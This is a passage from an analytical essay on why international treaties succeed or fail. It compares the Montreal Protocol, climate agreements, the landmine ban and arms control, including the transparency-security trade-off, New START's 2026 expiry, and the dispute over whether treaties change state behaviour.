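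In *After Hegemony*, Keohane (1984) accepted that American power helped create the postwar international economic institutions. He argued that such institutions are easier to maintain than to create, so they need not decay when the hegemon declines. Governments that share an interest in cooperating have reason to keep existing rules because replacing them would be difficult. This is plausible, but an institution can survive after it stops requiring much of its members, so survival alone is weak evidence that cooperation has continued.

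Stone, Slantchev and London (2008), in *Choosing How to Cooperate*, consider the original theory "rather thoroughly discredited" but think the distribution of power still matters. In their model, states repeatedly decide how much to contribute to a public good. The largest state chooses which others to ask and how much to demand, knowing that a higher demand will drive some of them away. A very large leader ends up with a small group that contributes a lot. As the leader declines, the group generally grows but contributes less.

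All these theories treat the leader as a state. *Political leadership and regime formation* (Young, 1991) looks instead at the individuals who negotiate. Structural leaders turn their state's power into bargaining leverage, through threats and promises. Entrepreneurial leaders broker deals and find terms that others can accept, and intellectual leaders supply the ideas that shape how negotiators see the problem. Only structural leaders need a powerful state behind them. Young thought that institutions form mostly through the interplay of these kinds of leadership.

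### American leadership on ozone

No single country could protect the ozone layer, whereas one rich lender might be able to stop a financial panic. Even if the United States had given up CFCs, growing emissions elsewhere would eventually have done almost as much damage, so to lead on ozone it had to change what other governments did.

In 1983, the United States began asking other countries to ban CFCs in aerosols, as it had already done, but its early attempts failed. Sunstein notes that the ban would have imposed costs on other countries while costing Americans little or nothing. When American officials warned in 1985 that ozone might suddenly collapse, European leaders accused them of "scare-mongering." The United States was about as powerful in 1983 as in 1987, when it succeeded, so power alone can't explain the different outcomes.

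By 1987 the United States wanted to eliminate nearly all CFCs, and Canada, New Zealand, Finland and Norway also supported strict controls. France, Italy and Britain led the European Community in urging the others to "wait and learn." In Washington, the EPA favored strict controls, but the Office of Management and Budget, which reviews regulations for the president, was skeptical. Some officials agreed with industry that a freeze might be justified but cuts would not.

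The Senate, by contrast, voted 80–2 to ask President Reagan to seek an immediate freeze, a prompt cut of at least half, and the virtual elimination of the chemicals. The administration settled its dispute in the EPA's favor after the economic advisers' study, but the American position still depended on fairly few people. Edward Parson, whose history Sunstein cites, thought the most important reason for the 50 percent cut was that a group of activist officials took an extreme position and held it for months against opposition at home and abroad.

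In early 1987, Senators John Chafee and Max Baucus also introduced bills to cut American use of CFCs and restrict imports from countries without similar controls. The bills did not pass, but European exporters had to consider that Congress might act alone if the talks failed. The threat of trade restrictions is the coercive side of the theory, and it was believable because American producers facing strict limits at home would have demanded protection from foreign competitors that faced none.

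It is hard to say how much the threat achieved. West Germany was moving toward strict controls for its own reasons, and Young observes that this helped the Americans by weakening the common position of Britain, France and Germany. The final cut of 50 percent was also well short of what the United States wanted, so it could not dictate terms.

Much of the other work did not need a great power. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) recounts how a Swedish proposal led the UN Environment Programme to set up the working group that drafted the Vienna Convention. Officials from Canada, four Nordic countries and the United States, known as the Toronto Group, then proposed a resolution calling for a protocol to follow the convention. Tolba, the programme's head, held private talks with difficult delegates and used what he learned to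 write his own proposals. In Young's terms, Tolba was an entrepreneurial leader, while Molina and Rowland, who first warned about CFCs, were intellectual leaders.

### The Multilateral Fund

Threats were less suitable for developing countries, which had done little to cause the problem. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's population were responsible for more than 90 percent of its CFCs. The 1987 treaty let developing countries increase their use up to a limit for ten years and then gave them another ten to halve it, but India and China still stayed out.

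In 1990, the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed in London to create the Multilateral Fund. It pays developing countries' agreed incremental costs, meaning the extra cost of switching to substitutes. India still worried about depending on foreign technology, but both India and China joined the protocol soon afterward. The Stimson Center reports that contributions to the fund had reached $5 billion by November 2023.

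This arrangement looks more like Snidal's group of states sharing a bill than like Kindleberger's single stabilizer, a benevolent hegemon. The first Bush administration initially refused to commit new money, and gave way only shortly before the London meeting, after allies, members of Congress and American companies objected. The donors divide the cost roughly as they divide the UN's budget, so the United States has been responsible for about a quarter of it, although by the EPA's estimates of the treaty's value to Americans, the country could have paid the whole $5 billion and still gained far more than it spent.

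Donors share control of the fund with recipients. Its executive committee has seven members from developing countries and seven from other countries, and a decision needs a two-thirds majority overall and a majority of each group. A recipient can therefore be more confident that the donors won't change the terms once it has given up its CFC factories.

The fund also helps explain why the ozone treaty did not follow the pattern in Stone and colleagues' model. Between 1987 and the early 1990s, more states joined even as the commitments deepened, because the payments and trade restrictions changed what a reluctant state would gain by joining. Without such measures, a leading state that demands deeper commitments should expect fewer states to join.

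### When the United States stood aside

A dominant state can also weaken a treaty by joining it. Sunstein attributes the lack of numerical limits in the 1992 climate convention to American resistance. The United States then became the first industrialized country to ratify it. The convention had excellent participation but required little.

When other governments tried to go further without the United States on the Kyoto Protocol, Russia could decide whether the treaty took effect. The treaty needed ratification by 55 states, including industrialized countries responsible for at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for about 36 percent of those emissions and Russia for about 17 percent. After President Bush rejected the treaty, the other industrialized countries could reach only about 47 percent without Russia.

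Russia's target under the Kyoto Protocol allowed it to emit far more than it did, but it still did not ratify the treaty until late 2004. Earlier that year, the European Union had agreed to support Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Putin had then promised to speed up ratification. The treaty came into force in February 2005. The European Union's leadership was enough to save the treaty, but the concessions reduced the emissions cuts it required, since Canada and Japan had also won generous credits for their forests. The European Union also could not make up for the missing American cuts.

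The ban on antipersonnel landmines was agreed without a dominant state leading it. In October 1996, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited other governments to return to Ottawa to sign a complete ban by the end of 1997. The negotiators worked outside the UN's disarmament conference, where any member could block a decision. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for mines in Korea, but the other governments refused. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the treaty without the United States.

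The treaty bans its members from using, making, stockpiling or transferring these mines. Members have four years to destroy their stockpiles and ten to clear mined land, though they can request more time for clearance. The ban was stricter than it would have been with the American exceptions. The number of members overstates participation, because Russia, China, India and Pakistan also stayed out, and several of Russia's neighbors have recently withdrawn. The treaty could work without the great powers partly because much of its benefit is local. A country that clears its minefields protects its own farmers, whatever the United States does, whereas a country that cuts its carbon emissions gets only a tiny share of the benefit.

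The Paris Agreement lets each country choose its own emissions target, and the targets are not legally binding. This let the Obama administration join without asking the Senate to approve a new treaty. The United States left in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021, and left again on January 27, 2026. No other member left after the first US withdrawal, which fits Keohane's view that institutions can outlast a leading state's support. But a country that has chosen its own target has little to gain by leaving, so its continued membership shows little about how much it will do without the United States.

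The European Union offers some evidence that governments will keep adopting demanding targets. In December 2025, when the second American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement was already under way, EU negotiators agreed to a binding target of cutting emissions to 90 percent below the 1990 level by 2040. Members can meet up to five percentage points of this with credits from abroad. However, the EU set the target through its own lawmaking, and the Paris Agreement did not require a cut of that size.

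### Leadership or self-interest

Sunstein presents American conduct on ozone as an example of a dominant state supplying a public good, but he explains it by self-interest. The United States expected to gain far more than it paid, and DuPont expected to sell substitutes. If self-interest fully explains American conduct, then leadership is just the first and third explanations applied to a very large country.

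American officials seem to have had some freedom to choose how hard to push for an ozone treaty, although they probably could not have pushed so hard for one that was expensive for Americans. In 1982, American delegates said they regretted the aerosol ban, but a year later the United States asked the rest of the world to copy it. Scientists' estimates of ozone loss were falling in this period, so new evidence of harm can't explain the change. Sunstein thinks the appointment of a new EPA administrator, William Ruckelshaus, played a part. In 1987, the government also demanded much larger cuts than DuPont wanted.

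The American reversals on the Paris Agreement are a similar case, because the country's exposure to climate damage did not change with each new president. But the parties draw support from different industries and regions, so someone who thinks interests explain everything could reply that the interests in power had changed.

It is also hard to show that a leader changed what others did. Powerful states may choose to lead where agreement is already likely, which would make leadership look more effective than it is. The best evidence would come from the records of the governments that gave way. The coercive version of the theory would gain support if British ministers discussed the American trade bills before they accepted cuts in CFCs, and the explanation based on industry would gain support if they mainly discussed the prospects of Imperial Chemical Industries, Britain's main producer. The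 company's prospects clearly mattered by 1990, when it had begun to see substitutes as a commercial opportunity and the European Community was pressing for a complete phase-out.

If a state gave up something significant to lead, that would be stronger evidence that leadership is a separate cause of a treaty's success. Canada's leadership on the landmine treaty is close to such a case, since Canada could not force other states to sign and gained little materially. But it also gave up little, because its forces did not depend on the mines.

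Another test is whether cooperation stalls when a powerful state steps back and other countries' interests stay the same. In 2009, two small island states, Micronesia and Mauritius, became the first countries to propose bringing HFCs under the Montreal Protocol. The resulting Kigali Amendment took effect in January 2019, more than three years before the United States ratified it. This case is an imperfect test, because the Obama administration had worked hard for the amendment and American firms already had replacements to sell.

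## How far the same factors explain arms control

Arms control covers agreements between states to limit their weapons or how they use them. In 1961 the American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin gave the most widely used definition, which Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009) reproduces. They treated arms control as part of military strategy. They argued that potential enemies also share interests, such as avoiding a war that neither wants, spending less on arms and limiting the violence if war breaks out. States can therefore cooperate on weapons without trusting each other.

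States have a lot to gain from arms control. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, according to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019). Two rivals that both halved their forces could keep roughly the same balance of power and save a great deal of money. Yet states have seldom agreed to anything like this.

### When the harm comes from a rival

CFCs harmed every country, including those that released them. A weapon, by contrast, protects its owner and threatens rivals, so a state that gives one up loses power over its rivals.

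This makes relative gains important. Suppose the two states in the earlier prisoner's dilemma are now deciding whether to give up a weapon, not a pollutant, and each subtracts half of the other's payoff from its own.

| | Own payoff only | Minus half the rival's |
|---|---|---|
| Both give it up | 1 | 0.5 |
| Only the rival does | 2 | 2.5 |
| Only this state does | −1 | −2 |
| Neither does | 0 | 0 |

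In the second column, cooperation is worth half as much, and the extra payoff from cheating doubles from 1 to 2. If the only penalty for cheating is that cooperation ends for good, a state in the first column will keep its word if it values next year's payoff at 50 percent or more of this year's, while a state in the second column must value it at 80 percent or more.

Uneven deals are the hardest to reach in arms control. B would accept a deal that gave A 3 and B 1 in an environmental treaty, but in an arms treaty B would count it as a loss of 0.5. This is one reason arms treaties so often set equal limits. Side payments like those of the Multilateral Fund are also awkward, since a rival could spend the money on weapons. The United States did pay to help Russia dismantle old Soviet weapons, but only after the Cold War ended.

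Cheating can also be decisive. A secret nuclear weapon could change the balance of power as soon as it was ready, whereas a secret CFC factory would slightly delay the recovery of the ozone layer, and other countries would have years to deal with it. Much therefore depends on the response window, which is the time a state has to react to a breakout (a secret or sudden resumption of the restricted activity) before it becomes decisive. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden bombs matter much less to a state that already faces a hundred.

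Finally, the danger depends on the rival's intentions. Britain and France could destroy each other's cities, but neither wants a treaty to prevent it. In *House of Cards* (1992), the strategist Colin Gray argued from such cases that rivals can agree to limits only when they hardly need them. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research institute, similarly argues that hostile states won't limit weapons they consider critical to their goals, and that Washington tends to overlook violations to preserve an agreement.

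### Why inspection can be dangerous

Coe and Vaynman think that fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation for the scarcity of arms control, can't be sufficient, because a state can prove that it isn't cheating by letting its rival's inspectors in. Inspectors who could go anywhere at any time would discover a violation at once. But someone who checks a base for banned missiles may also learn how to attack it. Donald Brennan, another early theorist of arms control, wrote that an agreement should reduce existing hazards by more than the controls themselves add. Coe and Vaynman examine this added risk.

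In their model, state B might arm and state A monitors it. An agreement can hold only if A is likely enough to detect cheating that B prefers to comply. But A must not learn so much that it would do better to attack B, or to build up its own forces, than to keep the agreement.

The table gives a simplified version with illustrative numbers. A and B are dividing something worth 100. An arms race wastes 20 and leaves each with 40, so an agreement could give each 50. If B arms secretly and succeeds, it gets 70. If A catches B first, B expels the inspectors and both return to the arms race. A has a 30 percent chance of catching B by spying alone, and inspections raise that chance.

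| Chance of catching B | B's payoff from cheating | A's payoff from exploiting inspections, if they expose few secrets | The same, if they expose many secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 61 | 40 | 40 |
| 50% | 55 | 42 | 48 |
| 70% | 49 | 44 | 56 |
| 90% | 43 | 46 | 64 |

If inspections expose few secrets, a 70 percent chance of detection is enough, because each state then prefers its 50 to what it would get by breaking the agreement. If inspections expose many secrets, no level of inspection works. B would cheat if the chance of detection were 50 percent, and A would attack if it were 70 percent. An unequal division doesn't help in this case either, because the two states' payoffs from breaking the agreement add up to more than 100 in every row.

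Coe and Vaynman find that without this trade-off between transparency and security, an agreement is always possible, however strong the temptation to cheat and however slowly the other side can respond. With perfect monitoring, A would see B's breakout immediately and could respond just as it would have without a treaty. This assumes that the treaty has not made A slower, but a state that had closed its weapons factories to comply might well be slower, so the response window still matters in practice.

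The trade-off is mildest for weapons that are large, slow to build and unlike anything civilian. It is worse when inspectors have to visit places that hold other secrets, and in closed societies, where inspections reveal more that outsiders don't already know. For example, reactors and enrichment plants that produce nuclear explosive material are few and hard to disguise. But a government could turn the material into bombs at any of its military bases, so a ban on that step would require much more intrusive inspections. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) similarly argue in *Dual Use Deception* that limits on technologies with both civilian and military uses are hardest to agree on when the two uses look alike and the technology is used throughout the economy and the armed forces.

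### Evidence for the trade-off

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing international inspectors. American officials took this as a sign that it was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein feared the inspections would help his enemies overthrow him. He had good reason to fear this, because the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. The office that had concealed the weapons programs also handled Saddam's personal security, so inspectors couldn't investigate one without learning about the other. Captured recordings show him and his officials discussing this danger.

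Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships in the Washington and London naval treaties, which had no inspections. These ships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could track them. Talks on armies and air forces failed. Factories could switch from making civilian aircraft to military ones, and France would not accept limits without inspections. Britain refused inspections because they would have revealed that its stocks of war material were dangerously low, which the head of its navy ministry called the "bareness of the cupboard." If the French had known, they might have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend them against Germany.

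Coe and Vaynman also compare two pairs of Cold War negotiations. An American proposal to freeze missile numbers failed in 1964, but the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) succeeded in 1972, after satellites had made it possible to count missile silos from space. Talks on intermediate-range missiles, which moved on trucks and could evade satellites, failed in 1983. The United States had proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realized it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. In 1987, the two sides agreed on narrower inspections. At one missile factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing details of other missiles.

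The Iraqi evidence is the most convincing because it shows what the government was worried about. The Cold War comparisons are weaker because other things changed between the cases too. In 1964 the United States had several times as many long-range missiles as the Soviet Union, and a freeze would have preserved its lead. By 1972 the two were roughly equal. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power between the two rounds of talks on intermediate-range missiles. Vaynman has since argued that political changes such as a new leader can themselves make agreements possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026).

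Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these cases accounted for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That share shows how important the cases are, but not how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans a whole class of weapons and has 193 members. By 2023 they had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 metric tons.

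The great powers lost little military capability by giving up chemical weapons, so their abatement cost was low. Troops with masks and protective suits can survive a gas attack, and the wind can blow the gas back. These states also already had substitutes in nuclear weapons and accurate conventional ones.

The chemical industry also supported the treaty. American manufacturers helped design the inspections and lobbied the Senate to ratify. They had almost no weapons business to lose. The treaty restricts trade in some chemicals with non-members, and the manufacturers said they could lose up to $600 million a year in sales if the United States stayed out. This resembles DuPont's support for the Montreal Protocol, except that these manufacturers were protecting existing trade and had no replacement to sell.

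Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention visit ordinary chemical plants as well as military sites, but the host may cover unrelated equipment. Inspectors can therefore check compliance without learning much else. Enforcement has been weaker. Syria joined in 2013 after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus, and international investigators later found that its forces had used sarin and chlorine again. Gas was still militarily useful against people without masks. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of another's territory, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years.

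The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspections. The United States had abandoned its biological weapons in 1969, believing that nuclear weapons were a sufficient deterrent. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then greatly expanded its program, using an ostensibly civilian organization, Biopreparat, that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted to the program only in 1992.

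The reasoning that applied to chemical weapons implies that the Soviet Union, with thousands of nuclear warheads, should have had little need for germ weapons. Its leaders evidently disagreed. An estimate of how much a government loses by giving up a weapon has to use that government's own view of the weapon's value, which a rival may not learn until years later. Inspections let members rely on each other's compliance without having to guess.

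Negotiators spent more than six years on an inspection system for biological weapons. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, saying the system would not catch cheaters and would endanger the secrets of its biological defense program and its companies. Drug companies, unlike chemical companies, had been wary of inspections from the start. A laboratory that grows a germ to make a vaccine looks much like one that grows it for a weapon, so the rejection is roughly what Coe and Vaynman would predict.

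### Alliances as a substitute for the bomb

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids all other members to have them. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have them by the 1970s. Nine states have them today, including India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003.

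The United States and the Soviet Union sponsored the treaty together. The Soviet Union had rejected an earlier American proposal, the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put all dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. Boudreaux and colleagues, as reported in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), argue that the Soviet government saw the 1946 plan as a way to preserve American dominance, whereas by 1968 the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop others from getting the bomb. Leadership by a single dominant state may help in trade or finance, but it can be a handicap when the other important party is its rival.

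For some members, an alliance was a substitute for nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan could probably have built their own, but the United States had promised to defend them with its weapons, which gave them most of the protection at a much lower cost. Such alliances also gave the United States leverage. South Korea started a secret nuclear weapons program in the early 1970s. After American officials warned that this would endanger the alliance, it ratified the treaty in 1975 and later dropped the program.

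An alliance is a less dependable substitute than a new coolant, because an ally can withdraw its protection. Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory in 1994 in return for assurances, not a promise of defense, and Russia invaded it anyway. Some states don't need a substitute. Sweden ended its nuclear weapons program even though it was neutral, and most members of the treaty never had a program, so they gave up very little by joining.

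### US–Soviet limits without a substitute

The United States and the Soviet Union limited their long-range nuclear forces from 1972 on, even though they had no substitute for these weapons and no others mattered more to either side. This counts against the strongest version of the skeptics' argument.

The limits worked partly because they left each side able to destroy the other after suffering an attack, so a few hidden missiles would not have changed the outcome of a war. Henry Kissinger had argued in the early 1960s that arms control should preserve a balance between retaliatory forces, not eliminate them. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 followed this logic by limiting defenses, because a state that could stop missiles might be more willing to attack. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) adds that the Nixon administration also used the treaty to seek an advantage over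 the Soviet Union. Rivals can want different things from an agreement, provided each expects to be at least as safe with it as without it.

The limits were also shallow. SALT I capped launchers, which satellites could count, but not warheads. Both countries then put several warheads on each missile, and their arsenals grew. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles went deeper, eliminating nearly 2,700 of them. But the superpowers had a substitute, because their other missiles could reach most of the same targets. The United States left that treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a banned missile.

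### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Five members of the landmine ban left it between December 2025 and February 2026. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all border Russia, which never joined the treaty, and all five said that the threat from Russia had grown. Mines slow an invading army, so doing without them became riskier after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Most other members had no such neighbor and stayed. The five that left are all in NATO, but evidently did not consider membership a good enough substitute for mines. Norway, which is also in NATO and borders Russia, decided to stay.

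Leaving was easy because the treaty requires only six months' notice from a country at peace. Many arms treaties have similar withdrawal clauses, and some require a reason. A state leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty or the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had to describe the extraordinary events behind its decision (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). States might refuse to join a treaty they can't leave, but if leaving is easy, the treaty lasts only as long as its members feel safe in it.

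New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on February 5, 2026. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 missiles and bombers, according to Africanews' *US Russia seek new arms talks as last nuclear pact expires* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) reports that President Putin had offered to respect these limits for another year, but President Trump declined. Russia then said it would stay within them as long as the United States did, according to PBS's *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*.

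The trade-off between transparency and security doesn't explain this failure very well. Satellites could still count missiles and bombers, and Russia was willing to keep the limits even though neither side had inspected the other since 2020. The bigger obstacle was China. American officials and members of Congress wanted a new treaty to cover its growing arsenal as well as Russia's new types of weapons, according to Bloomberg Government's *End of US-Russia Nuclear Pact Inspires Limits on New Weapons* (2026). But China has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000. This gives China less reason to accept limits, according to Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026).

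Parity is much harder to achieve among three rivals than between two. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that the United States now has to deter two nuclear peers at once. If it therefore insisted on as many warheads as Russia and China combined, while Russia insisted on as many as the United States, both demands could be met only if China had none.

On November 19, 2026, the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement included no steps toward limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Trump said the same day that when he asks China to stop building weapons, it asks him to give up 2,000. Xi Jinping did not repeat China's usual condition that the other two countries make deep cuts before it will negotiate,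 which may leave some room for talks.

Two days later in Geneva, the 128 parties to a convention on conventional weapons agreed to spend two years drafting an international instrument on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Most wanted a binding treaty, but the United States and Russia, which have the technology, were reluctant, and every decision required consensus. The parties therefore agreed to "elaborate" an instrument instead of negotiating one, according to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate" and that the instrument's legal status remains unsettled.

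Nearly every explanation predicts a weak outcome here, so the case provides little evidence for one over another. The weapons are valuable in war, and the leading military powers don't want to lose them. Compliance would also be difficult to check, because a drone that needs a human operator and one that doesn't may differ only in their software, which armies would be especially reluctant to let rivals examine. The majority could negotiate a ban outside the convention, where no single state could block it, as supporters of the landmine ban did. But the states that matter most would probably stay out, however many others signed.

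### Which explanations carry over

Of these factors, abatement cost applies best to arms control, provided it includes the military value each government sees in a weapon. This value can rise suddenly, as it did for Russia's neighbors. Vulnerability applies less directly. A state that is more vulnerable to environmental damage should want stricter treaty rules, but a state that fears its rival may want either limits on both sides or more weapons of its own. Its choice depends largely on whether it can check what the rival is doing.

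Arms control treaties are in one respect easier to make self-enforcing than climate treaties, because the threat of retaliation is more credible. If one of two rivals starts building missiles, the other has a strong reason to build them too, for its own protection. In a climate treaty with a hundred members, the other 99 may not want to punish a violator by polluting more, since that would hurt them too. With only two parties, there is also nobody else whose restraint a country can free ride on. But the threat works only if the other side discovers the violation in time to respond.

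Substitutes matter in arms control too, but the substitute for a weapon is usually an alliance or another weapon. Industry matters less than it did for CFCs, because governments are the main customers for arms and decide what they need. Industry support did help where inspectors had to enter private factories. Leadership by one dominant state seems to help least, because its rivals suspect that it wants to preserve its lead. Limits on the most powerful weapons came when two rivals were roughly equal and both preferred to stay that way.

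## Do treaties change what states do?

The evidence so far mostly concerns which agreements states make and who joins them, not whether those agreements then change what states do. Good compliance doesn't show that a treaty changed anything. In the example at the start, all ten countries complied with the 90-ton limit, but the treaty had no effect.

### Keeping easy promises

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, argued that many real treaties are like this. They imagined a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She counts the mistakes at concerts there and in a district that kept its rehearsals. She finds few in either and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But an orchestra that rehearses less can avoid embarrassment by playing easier music. Governments also choose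 what to attempt, and they seldom spend years negotiating rules they expect to break. If they comply without the threat of punishment, they may have avoided promises that would need enforcement.

The deeper a treaty is, the more a state can gain by breaking it. The table shows this for two of the FAO's states, each of which cuts 40 units when acting alone. A state that cheats goes back to cutting 40 units for a year while the other complies.

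| Cut required of each state | Yearly gain to each from the treaty | Extra gain from cheating for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 87.5 | 12.5 |
| 60 | 150 | 50 |
| 80 | 200 | 200 |

Raising the required cut from 50 to 60 units less than doubles the value of the treaty but makes cheating four times as tempting. At 80 units, the best level for the two states together, a year of cheating gains as much as a year of the treaty is worth. Downs and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model of two countries that start with 100 percent tariffs. Threatening to return to high tariffs for two periods could sustain a 5 percent cut, but even threatening to return to them forever could sustain a cut of only about 37 percent.

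They thought the historical record fitted this. SALT II, for example, would have let the superpowers increase their nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 percent. They acknowledged that the arms treaties at the end of the Cold War made much larger cuts, but questioned how deep those treaties were, since the Soviet system that had built the weapons was collapsing.

### Management or enforcement

Downs and colleagues were responding to what they called the managerial school, whose best-known members were the legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes. The Chayeses held that states generally comply with treaties and seldom violate them deliberately. They attributed most violations to unclear wording, a lack of money or staff to carry out promises, or social and economic changes that governments can't control.

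On this view, punishment is mostly a mistake. Only powerful states can impose sanctions, usually on weak ones, and retaliation may set off more retaliation. The Chayeses preferred to settle disputes by discussion, help struggling governments, and make everyone's behavior easier to observe. They argued that a high chance of discovery deters cheating even without sanctions, because it reduces the cheater's expected gain.

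The two sides disagree most about how often states face a prisoner's dilemma. If states usually only need to coordinate, as when they agree on radio frequencies, nobody gains by cheating and enforcement hardly matters. Downs and colleagues conceded that their argument would then fail. They also conceded that nobody can observe governments' payoffs directly, so they looked for indirect evidence.

In world trade, enforcement became stricter as the rules did. Under the GATT, the earlier trade agreement, a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling, and the members had authorized retaliation only once. When governments agreed to much deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization, whose rulings took effect unless every member rejected them. Governments evidently believed that deeper commitments needed stronger enforcement. This doesn't prove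 they were right, and trade may be a special case, because a country can retaliate by raising its own tariffs.

Some violations are deliberate. Under the Washington naval treaty, Japan and Italy built cruisers about 20 percent heavier than they announced, which is hard to blame on unclear wording or a shortage of staff. But the managerial school, which attributes most violations to problems like these, also has a good case. The Montreal Protocol both helps poor countries pay for their cuts and threatens trade restrictions, so we can't tell from its record which of the two approaches works.

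### The argument over Montreal

Downs and colleagues counted even the Montreal Protocol as shallow, relying partly on early work by the economists Sandler and Murdoch (1994). In *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, Sandler and Murdoch suggested that the treaty "may be more symbolic than a true instance of cooperation."

*The voluntary provision of a pure public good* (Murdoch and Sandler, 1997) sets out the test behind this claim. In its theory, each state acting alone makes whatever cut suits it, and richer states choose to pay for more protection. If states have similar preferences, their cuts should rise almost linearly with national income. Cuts in CFC emissions between 1986 and 1989 fit this pattern after Murdoch and Sandler adjusted for differences in political freedom and, less clearly, in latitude. The same method gave a different result for the Helsinki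 Protocol on sulfur, perhaps because sulfur harms some countries much more than others. This result makes the test more credible because it shows that a treaty can fail it.

However, cooperation could produce much the same line. If a treaty made every country cut emissions by half, larger economies would also make larger cuts in tons. Murdoch and Sandler therefore pointed to other facts too. Few countries had ratified the treaty by 1989. Countries that had not ratified it cut their emissions by 41 percent on average, and developing countries cut theirs by more than 45 percent, although the treaty required less of them.

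Swanson and Mason (2002) replied in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements* that the treaty itself explains these cuts. Developing countries could claim a ten-year delay, and later money from the Multilateral Fund, only if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person. They therefore had reason to cut their use before joining, and to wait to join until the fund's terms were settled. This explanation is plausible for countries close to or above the limit, but those already well below it did not need to cut to qualify.

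The data are also a problem. Few countries published their CFC emissions, so the World Resources Institute, an American research organization, had estimated many of them. According to *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?* (Wagner, 2009), these estimates exaggerated the cuts and seem to have created a false link between cuts and income. For example, suppose world emissions fall from 1,000 to 800, and a researcher divides both totals among countries by the size of their chemical industries. A country with 20 percent of the industry will appear to have cut 40, and one with 2 percent will appear to have cut 4, whatever they really did.

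When Wagner repeated the analysis with figures that governments had reported to the UN, the straight line disappeared. Murdoch and Sandler (2009) replied in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol* that policymakers could respond only to the information available at the time, which Murdoch and Sandler took to be the institute's figures. This defense is weak, because the test depends on what countries actually cut, and the institute published its estimates in 1990 and 1992. Their better argument is that the main producers probably stockpiled CFCs before switching to substitutes, which could distort the UN figures.

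Swanson and Mason tried to estimate what would have happened without the treaty. They used the period from 1976 to 1988, when governments knew that CFCs might harm the ozone layer but no treaty limits were in force. For 29 countries, they estimated how production per person depended on income per person. Leaving out the adjustments for particular years and countries, their equation is

production = 3.56*y* − 0.111*y*² + 0.30 × last year's production,

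where *y* is income in thousands of 1986 dollars. The first term makes production rise with income and the second eventually makes it fall. The turning point is at 3.56 ÷ (2 × 0.111), or about $16,000.

Most of the world was far below this income. Swanson and Mason projected that without the treaty, production of the two main CFCs in 2050 would be 2.3 to 2.8 times its 1988 level. The richest countries would have stopped production on their own, but the poorest group's share would have grown from less than 20 percent to more than 75 percent. The treaty required every country to stop by 2010.

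The projection is much less certain than it looks. In 1988, only the United States and Canada had incomes above the turning point, so there was little evidence of what countries do beyond it. The income terms are also not statistically significant at the usual level. The production figures are estimates based on each country's share of the world output of two related chemicals, so they may have faults like those Wagner found. The projection is also too low, because the data leave out China and any country that might have started production later.

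A more serious problem, which biases the result in the opposite direction, is that the projection assumes governments would have kept behaving as they did between 1976 and 1988. But the ozone hole became known only in 1985, and DuPont promised to phase out CFCs in 1988. Even without a treaty, a poor country in 2020 would have had better substitutes and known more about the danger than a rich country did in 1980.

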